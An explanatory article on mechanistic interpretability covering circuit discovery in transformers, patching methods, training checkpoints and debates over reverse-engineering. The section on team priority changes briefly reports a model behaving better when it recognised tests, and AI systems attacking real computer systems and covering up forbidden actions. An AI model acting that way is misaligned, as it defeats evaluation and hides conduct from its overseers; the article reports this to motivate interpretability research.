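# Reverse-engineering neural network circuits, and what studying their formation during training adds

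## What is a circuit, and what does training do to it?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that carries out an identifiable computation, such as detecting a curve in an image or copying a name that appeared earlier in a text. Finding circuits and working out what they do is a central task of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. This work is needed because engineers choose a network's architecture, training data and training procedure, but do not write the computations that result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

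Most of this research analyzes networks that have already been trained. A smaller body of work tracks how the same circuits develop during training, from random initial weights until they work.

### Networks and training

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers stored in the network, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. A neuron is a unit that produces one activation.

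Before training the weights are random. Training changes them so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a language model, the loss on one word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. A probability of 0.5 for the correct word means a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 means a loss of about 4.6. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, how the average loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step downhill:

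$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \lambda w\right)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each update. The term $\lambda w$ is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each update, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it back up. Each update uses a fresh batch of data and counts as one training step. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at one step.

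This rule has no term for circuits. The gradient for one weight depends on the current values of all the others, so whether changing one component helps depends on what the rest of the network already does. Any circuit in the finished network has built up over many small steps, each determined by the gradient at the weights' values at that time.

During training, a model can get better at a prediction and then worse. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) follows how Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million weights, completes the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" over the course of training. At step 16 the model spread its probability almost evenly over its vocabulary, with no word above about 0.0003. "Tokyo" stayed near zero until roughly step 1,000 and first became the top prediction at step 8,000. Its probability then fell to 0.030 at step 32,000 and was 0.082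 when training ended at step 143,000. It was the top prediction at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints examined. The probability of the common word "the" rose in the middle of training and then fell. This is one prompt and one very small model, so it doesn't establish a general law of learning, but it shows that a network doesn't always keep a fact it has acquired.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in Pythia-70M). That vector starts off the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps at each position in the text. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who carried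 circuit research over from image models to transformers, describe the stream as a communication channel between layers. If one leaves out some rescaling steps, its content after $L$ layers is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the two kinds of layer. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask what each term contributed to it, and this makes transformers easier to take apart than they might otherwise be.

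Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several attention heads that work in parallel (Pythia-70M has eight in each of its six layers). At position $i$, a head scores the current position and every earlier one for relevance, converts the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one, and writes the result to the stream:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

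Here $x_j$ is the content of the stream at position $j$. Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula has two separable parts. The weights $A_{ij}$ determine which positions the head takes information from, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what information it moves. The rest of the computation happens in the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which contain the neurons and act on each position separately. These layers often transform features or retrieve stored facts.

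The last step is the unembedding, which has one vector $w_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the stream's final state $h$, so $\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Training changes the unembedding too, and this complicates any attempt to date what a model has learned. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, split the change in a logit between two checkpoints into three terms. If $h$ and $w_v$ are the values at the earlier checkpoint, and $h'$ and $w'_v$ those at the later one, the logit changes by

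$$(h' - h) \cdot w_v \;+\; (w'_v - w_v) \cdot h \;+\; (h' - h) \cdot (w'_v - w_v)$$

A correct answer can become more likely because the internal state improved, because the unembedding improved, or because the two changed together. One example is the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" in Pythia-1B at step 1,000. With the unembedding from that step, the model ranked the wrong verb, "is", above "are". Applying the unembedding from the end of training to the same internal state reversed the ranking. The state already carried information about the plural subject, but the output did not yet reflect it.

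To see how these parts can work together, suppose a text mentions Tomas Brandt, and the word "Tomas" appears again some sentences later. If each name is one token, a good prediction for the next token is "Brandt". A transformer with no layers, in which the embedding feeds straight into the unembedding, can only learn which token tends to follow which. That is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack", but it doesn't help with a pair of names that never occurred in the training data.

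An attention head can solve the problem by copying. At the second "Tomas", it attends to the earlier "Brandt", and its output raises the logit for "Brandt". It can find the right position only if a head in an earlier layer has marked in the residual stream there that the preceding token was "Tomas". Elhage and colleagues named these copying heads induction heads and found them only in models with at least two attention layers. The copying head, the earlier head and the connection between them make up a circuit.

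### Features, circuits and the hypotheses of 2020

The term and the research programme behind it go back to Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay based mostly on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in the space of activations.
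- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand rigorously.
- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They called this universality.

They compared these to three claims that Theodor Schwann made about biological cells in 1839, one of which was badly wrong. They thought a strong hypothesis was worth stating clearly even if it might turn out to be false.

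A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, sometimes with a single neuron and sometimes with a weighted combination of neurons. The essay's best-supported case is a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own angle, so that the family covers the full circle. Olah and colleagues examined the weights that feed these neurons from simpler curve detectors one stage earlier. Between two detectors for the same angle, the weights form a small grid, with strong positive values along the shape of the curve. Detectors for the opposite angle inhibit the later neuron. The weights therefore show how the neurons detect curves. The researchers also set all the weights by hand according to their account of the circuit, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This is a demanding test, because a wrong account would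 probably have produced neurons that behaved differently.

They had much less evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors and one other kind of low-level detector in several image networks, and they called this evidence anecdotal.

The definitions have shifted a little since the 2020 essay, in which the nodes of a circuit are features. Barez and colleagues also allow whole components, such as an attention head or an MLP layer, as does much work on language models, including the name-copying example. They also require that a feature's activation correlate with a concept and that changing the feature change the related behaviour. They distinguish a weak form of universality, in which different networks arrive at similar algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations converge. Recurring circuits and attention patterns support the weak form. The evidence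 for the strong form is thinner, and recent studies have found it fragile.

Single neurons often make poor units of analysis, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things (one in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars). The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. This works well as long as overlapping features rarely occur together. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with mixed responses can also arise without it.

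### Two questions about the same circuit

One can ask of the name-copying circuit what it computes, and one can ask how it came to be there.

A researcher can study what a circuit does in a single set of weights, by checking which positions the head attends to, what it adds to the stream, and whether the prediction of "Brandt" gets worse when the head is removed. Explaining where the circuit came from takes more than that one set of weights. A network with random weights has no copying circuit, so this one must have appeared during training. Explaining its origin means finding out when it appeared, what the head was doing before, and which training texts made copying useful. It also means finding out whether the two heads developed together or one had to be in place before the other could be useful, and whether a second run with a different random start would have produced the same circuit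 in another layer, or none at all. The final weights equal the initial weights plus the sum of all the updates, so they do not show the order in which those updates happened.

Knowing how a circuit forms does not establish what it does. Suppose the copying head appears just as the model begins to complete repeated names correctly. The timing makes the head a plausible cause, but many other things in the network change over the same stretch of training, and only a direct test on the head can show that it is responsible. Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between studies that try to explain development itself and studies that use it to learn about the model's mechanisms. Studies of the second kind need stronger evidence for their claims.

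### Public checkpoint suites

For several years, few researchers could study how circuits form in realistic language models, because they had only the finished models. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the best-known model families and, for each family, counted the public checkpoints of the model that had the fewest. GPT-2 and T5 had one, OPT had two, BLOOM had eight and GPT-Neo had thirty.

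Biderman and colleagues' Pythia suite has 154 checkpoints for every model. It originally had 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a version with near-duplicates removed. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens. The checkpoints cover the untrained network, then step 1 and each doubling up to step 512, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000. All the models in each set of eight were trained on the same data in the same order, so a difference between a small and a large one at a given step cannot come from their training data. Biderman and colleagues also published the tools to reconstruct the exact batch used at each step.

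This makes it possible to repeat part of a training run with changed data. In one of their case studies, they repeated the last 7 per cent of a run, and separately the last 21 per cent, with most of the masculine pronouns in the data switched to feminine ones. The resulting models scored lower on a targeted measure of gender bias. The suite has since grown. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads come to handle ambiguous words, used a version that includes models as small as 14 million weights and nine extra training runs from different random starts. These extra runs let researchers separate what training reliably produces from what happens by chance in a single run.

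The Allen Institute for AI took the same approach with larger models. Its first release, described in *OLMo* (2024), included more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, and tools that show which data the model saw at each one. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) argues that many kinds of research into how models behave need more than the final weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents models of 7 and 32 billion weights, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and released with checkpoints and data from every stage. Unlike Pythia, this release covers the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason step by step.

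Public checkpoints limit how precisely researchers can date an event in training. He and colleagues found that the unembedding in Pythia reorganises between about step 512 and step 1,600, roughly the first one per cent of training. Pythia's dense schedule has only two saved models in that range, at steps 512 and 1,000. Studies that compare several model families often use far fewer checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled about 20 per model from within the first trillion tokens. That is enough to compare the order in which broad skills appear, but it would miss a circuit that forms within a few thousand steps. Anyone who needs more detail has to train a model and save it more often, which is one reason much of the detailed work on circuit formation uses very small networks.

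## How is a circuit found in a finished model?

To find a circuit in a finished model, researchers choose one narrow behaviour and interfere with the model's components to see which ones the behaviour depends on. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI model with 124 million weights and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. The model is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still test new methods on this task, and some have followed the same circuit through training.

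### The task and the tools

The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object, and a simple rule finds it: of the names in the text, pick the one that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues measured how well the model does this by the logit difference

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{Mary}} - \ell_{\text{John}}$$

A logit difference of $\Delta$ makes "Mary" $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely as "John" after the softmax. GPT-2 small's average logit difference over 100,000 such prompts was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. The logit difference is unaffected by anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as the information that a person's name should come next.

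The researchers also needed a corrupted prompt that lacks the information the task depends on. They swapped in three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so the prompt has no right answer. Any difference between the model's activations on the two prompts comes from the names.

The bluntest intervention is ablation. Setting a head's output to zero works poorly because later layers may rely on the head's average output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, so they instead replaced the output with its average over corrupted prompts, which contain three different names. Ordinary prompts always repeat one name, so a head that signals a repeated name does so on all of them. If the average came from ordinary prompts, it would still contain that signal, and ablating the head would seem to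 do nothing. Averaging over the three-name prompts removes the signal because no name is repeated.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the activations, then runs it on the original prompt, replaces one head's output with the stored one, and lets the later layers recompute. If $\Delta$ drops sharply, the head carried information that the answer needs. But the head may have written "Mary" into the output directly or supplied something that a later head used. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, distinguishes these cases. It sends the corrupted output along one chosen route, for instance from the head straight to the logits, and leaves the other attention heads' inputs unchanged.

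### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, looking at each stage for the earlier heads that the ones they had just found depended on. They ended up with 26 heads. These are the main types, in the order in which the model uses them:

| Type of head | Where it attends | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | From each token to the one before | Marks the token after the first "John" as following "John" |
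| Induction | From the second "John" to the token after the first | Signals that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Duplicate-token | From the second "John" to the first | Gives the same signal by a shorter route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | From the last token to the second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | From the last token to the earlier names, mostly "Mary" | Copies that name to the output |

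Wang and colleagues found three name movers by path patching straight to the logits. All three are in the last quarter of the model, and on average they put 59 per cent of their attention on the right name. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, the team took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by the head's $W_O W_V$ and read off the logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

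The next step is to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head scores each earlier position by comparing a key computed there with a query computed at the current position. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four S-inhibition heads. Patching those four heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect.

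The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with altered position signals. This reduced $\Delta$ by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. So a head can do different things in different tasks. Induction heads predict the next token in the Tomas Brandt example, but here they supply a pointer to an earlier position.

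The researchers then removed all the name movers at once, and $\Delta$ fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which had contributed little before, took over the copying. Wang and colleagues picked out eight of these and called them backup name movers. They guess that the backups arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. Because other heads can compensate in this way, an ablation can make an important head look dispensable.

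The account also implies that the model should make more mistakes when both names occur twice, because it relies on detecting repeats. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary's day just before John hands over the gift. The share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 to 23 per cent. In a control with the same extra sentence about John, it was 0.4 per cent. This is decent evidence for the account, although Wang and colleagues concede that one could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit. The account covers only attention heads. The researchers left every MLP layer running, and the model could not do the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first.

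### Automatic discovery

Working backwards by hand takes a lot of time. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges if one counts the connections into each head's queries, keys and values separately, and patching them all means a separate run for each edge on each prompt. Neel Nanda's edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once, from two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, which computes gradients:

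$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ on the original and the corrupted prompt, $x_v$ is the input to a later component $v$, and $m$ is the measure of performance, such as $\Delta$. The gradient is how fast $m$ changes for a very small change in $x_v$, and EAP multiplies it by the change that patching would make.

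Real changes aren't small, so the estimate can be far off. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared EAP's scores with true patching effects and found that the scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance. On average EAP overstated an edge's effect by a factor of about two.

It can also miss an edge. Suppose $m$ depends on an activation $x$ as $\min(x, 1)$, with $x = 3$ on the original prompt and $x = 0$ on the corrupted one. Patching would lower $m$ from 1 to 0, but the curve is flat at $x = 3$, so the gradient and the score are both zero. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses circuits to edit what models know, describes the result as "broken" circuits that lack key intermediate nodes.

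EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced, averages the gradient over $n$ points on the way from the corrupted input to the original one:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\right|_{k/n}$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest. Its average, 1/3, times the change of −3 gives −1, the true effect. In a real network, many activations change together along the way, so the score is still an approximation. On many tasks, EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than plain EAP, though circuits built from true patching effects were sometimes more faithful than either.

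To turn scores into a circuit, researchers average them over a dataset, rank the edges by the size of their scores and keep the top $k$. They give every other edge its value from the corrupted prompt and compute the circuit's faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge corrupted. The circuit's size is the smallest $k$ that reaches a target, usually 80 per cent or more, on prompts held back for testing. It is the smallest only among circuits that follow the ranking, so a better search might find a smaller one. The target is also a free choice. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports circuit size at several targets from 85 per cent up, and its result depends on the target.

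### What a faithful circuit does and doesn't establish

Wang and colleagues' circuit reached 87 per cent of the full model's performance on their version of this measure. A high score means that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, on average over that dataset, when everything else is ablated in that way. The model may still use other parts. If it contained two separate circuits that could each do the task alone, either one would be perfectly faithful but only half of the explanation.

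Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both. They did so when the removed heads were a random set or all the heads of one type. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 in $\Delta$, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the two negative ones, was about as faithful as the full circuit. So the researchers could not have identified the backup heads by testing faithfulness alone, and quite different explanations can pass that test.

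The dataset matters as much as the measure. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition with entity binding, two tasks that a model handles in different ways. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to say what one of the boxes contains. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. EAP-IG then returned a single circuit for the mixture, which scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. A researcher could not tell from those two scores that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

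The same can happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, or in the passive voice. They found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it worked on the others. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. For indirect object identification, only 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions, and none of the 7 in GPT-2 small did. For repeated sequences, the task that depends on induction heads, all 9 pairs transferred in both directions.

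These results don't show that a separate mechanism exists for every phrasing. Rai and colleagues mostly compared circuits of a fixed size, the top 5 per cent of edges, and larger ones might transfer better. The median edge overlap was also only modestly lower for pairs that failed to transfer in both directions (0.45) than for pairs that succeeded in both (0.54). When transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other. Still, a circuit found on 15 sentence templates has been shown only for those templates until someone tests it on others. Rai and colleagues propose first grouping prompts by their attribution scores and then looking for a circuit in each group, treating the groups as hypotheses to test.

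### From components to features

An edge between a head and an MLP layer shows where information goes but not what it is, and an MLP layer is a very coarse unit. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025), from Anthropic, addresses this with a replacement model, in which cross-layer transcoders substitute for the MLP layers. A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using features. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes each easier to interpret than a typical neuron. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at all later ones. A feature that would otherwise recur in successive layers can then appear once, which makes the circuits much simpler.

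For a given prompt, the researchers can then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features and whose edges are the direct effects of one feature on another. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is accurate about the original only to the extent that the two models match. It also covers only one prompt. A more ambitious aim would be to read the connections between features directly from the weights, which would cover all prompts at once.

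The obstacle is interference, which arises because features in superposition share a small number of dimensions, so the connections between them cannot all take the values that would be best for each. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), also from Anthropic, suggests that "the pivotal question" for understanding a whole network may be whether one can ignore the resulting unwanted connections. The researchers had seen signs of these in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, where many connections went unused across millions of tokens.

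In *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson found clear cases of interference weights in a one-layer transformer they trained, which has 2.9 million weights. They calculated its virtual weights, the direct effect of every token, position or feature on every other unit it feeds. For the most direct path, the virtual weight from input token $t$ to output token $v$ is $w_v \cdot h_0(t)$, the dot product of $v$'s unembedding vector and $t$'s embedding vector. A vocabulary of 4,096 tokens gives about 16.8 million such pairs, but the embedding and unembedding contain only about 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set each pair's weight independently.

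One resulting connection makes no sense. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which requires "E" after "IN", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, but in practice it has very little effect because other paths override it.

Turner and colleagues therefore scored each virtual weight by how much it changes the output, not by its size. On this score "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place. Removing the 70 per cent of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1 per cent. But the model has about 331 million virtual weights, and 47.6 per cent of those they sampled helped on average. Even the 2.4 per cent that account for 90 per cent of the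 estimated benefit would outnumber the weights of the original model. So they could identify interference, but removing it did not leave a readable circuit. They think a better choice of units is more likely to help than better pruning.

In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem during training. They trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, which leaves fewer connections to explain, and then pruned them to isolate a circuit for each task. According to Turner and colleagues, sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable, and larger models improved the trade-off. They also report that Drori repeated the setup and found that the small, readable circuits could be unfaithful to what the model computes. A circuit in a specially trained sparse model also doesn't explain the dense models that companies deploy.

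### The case for neurons

These methods all assume that neurons are poor units of analysis. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the 2020 essay that made superposition prominent, now thinks this assumption was a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata (2026) argues that the field misread its original evidence. The 2020 example was a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata says that no later neuron uses that combination, and attributes the unreadable neurons in the last layer to the model's architecture and weak tools. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the model has later architectural improvements but the same size and training data.

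Cammarata's alternative explanation for mixed neurons comes partly from watching them form. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it had unrelated jobs. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job (counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately) and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as a single job.

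The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports measurements that are more useful for judging the claim. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. A judge model given only a description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

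This is good evidence that strong activations have describable causes, but random text is an easy comparison, and the simulation result applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions. The Anthropic experiment three months earlier raises a harder objection. Turner and colleagues treat neurons as mixed units, a view Goodfire disputes, but their clearest case of interference is a direct connection from an input token to an output token, which involves no neurons. That connection is misleading even though the meaning of both ends is clear. Even if Goodfire is right about neurons, researchers would still have to find out which connections between them matter.

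### Changes of aim at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

By the time Goodfire made this case, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the largest, had stopped treating complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced the change in December 2025. The criticism came from researchers who had worked on circuits themselves, including Nanda, who introduced EAP, and Arthur Conmy, who helped find the circuit in GPT-2 small.

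They were disappointed with the progress of the ambitious programme, including their own work on it, partly because of superposition and partly because transcoders and similar methods leave a substantial error that shows no sign of going away. Networks also compensate for damage, as the backup name movers do, which makes ablation results hard to interpret. And current models write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so a single prediction is a small part of what needs explaining.

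Nanda and colleagues also thought that partial understanding had proved more useful than expected. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests dropped to zero, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8 per cent, and they did not need a circuit to do this. Nanda and colleagues now judge research by whether it succeeds on concrete tasks of this kind. They call complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and don't argue that others should stop pursuing it.

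Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is mostly because of what newer models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it does write may catch less. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

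Both decisions reflect a judgement about what is worth doing in the next few years, and neither shows that complete reverse-engineering is impossible. Goodfire is still pursuing it, with neurons as the units, and Barez and colleagues still list it among the field's six main orientations. Other researchers are trying to split the weight matrices into simple parts, only a few of which matter for any one input, and have got as far as models the size of GPT-2. Within Anthropic, Turner and colleagues were still working towards a readable account of a whole network in August 2026. They would consider a set of units better if researchers could use it to discard the vast majority of connections as ineffective or harmful and interpret the few that remain.

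## What can a finished model not tell us about its circuits?

If researchers eventually learn to read a whole network the way a programmer reads well-documented code, they might no longer have any use for a record of how training produced it.

The case against history starts from the fact that a finished model's output depends only on its weights and its input. (If the model picks its next word at random, the weights and the input still fix the probabilities.) Write $w_T$ for the final weights and $w_0, \ldots, w_{T-1}$ for the weights at every earlier step. The probability of an output $y$ on an input $x$ is then

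$$P(y \mid x, w_T, w_{T-1}, \ldots, w_0) = P(y \mid x, w_T)$$

What a model computes now depends on its final weights, not on the weights it had earlier in training. Two models with the same architecture and the same final weights compute the same thing, even if one learned its weights from a trillion words and someone set the other's by hand. Olah and colleagues did something close to this when they set the weights of curve detectors themselves. So a complete account of the final weights would also be a complete account of the present computation, and the training history would add nothing to it.

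Working from the weights is appealing largely because they are a finite list. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, points out that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to check them all, even counting only realistic ones. Another essay in the thread describes an image model that detects dog heads. One layer earlier, the model has detectors for snouts and fur, which a simple classifier can combine to predict dog heads very accurately. A researcher who relied on that correlation would place the dog-head detector a layer too early. Tracing the computation itself avoids this mistake, which is why the essay calls mechanistic interpretability an "epistemic foundation".

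The argument is valid, but it applies only to what one model computes now, and it assumes a complete account of that computation, which nobody has for any large language model. It leaves open where a circuit came from, which of several partial accounts to believe, and whether other models contain the same circuit.

### Where the circuit came from

Naomi Saphra, who has worked on language model training for about a decade, is a prominent critic of the focus on finished models. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way. A researcher might find a neuron that activates when the model is about to write French, and show that raising its activation produces more French. This explains part of how the model writes French, but not why the neuron came to have that effect or whether the same thing would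 happen in another training run.

More detail about the final weights wouldn't help us work out how a circuit formed, because different training runs could in principle end at the same weights. Explaining why a model has one mechanism rather than another also depends partly on what other networks training could have produced.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, which Saphra co-wrote, that most mechanistic interpretability "remains fundamentally descriptive". They say it reports which computations a model performs without asking why those computations developed or how to produce them on purpose. They want a science that can predict what training will produce, intervene in it and eventually design it.

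The charge that circuit research is descriptive is fair when it comes to the origins of circuits. It is less fair if it means that circuit researchers make no risky predictions. Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small implied that a second mention of Mary would lead the model to make mistakes, and it did. They also guessed that the backup name movers arise from dropout, but they could not check this by studying that one finished model.

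### One network, many explanations

Without complete accounts, researchers have to choose among partial ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests single out one explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, with only 18 connections in total.

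There are many ways to build XOR out of simpler logic gates. One is to compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second false. Another is to compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true. Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps, so it seems reasonable to ask which steps the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by running every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 labellings in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

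They then worked in the opposite direction, from algorithms to the network. They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons whose activations could represent the intermediate steps. A match passed only if intervening on a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always gave the same output. Both algorithms passed, with a total of 159 different placements in the network.

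Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. They also trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

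These are toy networks, and part of the ambiguity probably comes from the task. XOR has only four different inputs, apart from some added noise, so a wrong explanation can easily fit them all. Networks that computed several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Running a circuit on its own is also a fairly weak test, for the same reason a high faithfulness score is. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every component an explanation leaves out. They accept that large models might behave differently but think somebody would have to show why.

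Researchers can read every weight in the XOR network and try every input, but they still can't say which algorithm it uses. This is a problem for the argument against studying training history. It is also a problem for the argument in favor, because if two explanations agree about every possible intervention on the finished network, there may be no further fact about its present computation for history to reveal. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities and make identical predictions. History can help only if the explanations differ in some way that earlier tests missed. That is normal in a large model, because researchers can run only a tiny fraction of the possible tests.

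### Using history to choose between explanations

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra gives an example from her own work. She and her colleagues trained text classifiers from different random seeds, and the finished models fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that each cluster occupied its own basin, a region of low loss that is hard for training to leave. But the finished models could equally well be explained by one cluster containing slower runs that would have joined the better cluster with more training. The researchers used checkpoints to distinguish between these explanations. As training went on, models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it, as one would expect if they were trapped, although some models did cross to the better cluster.

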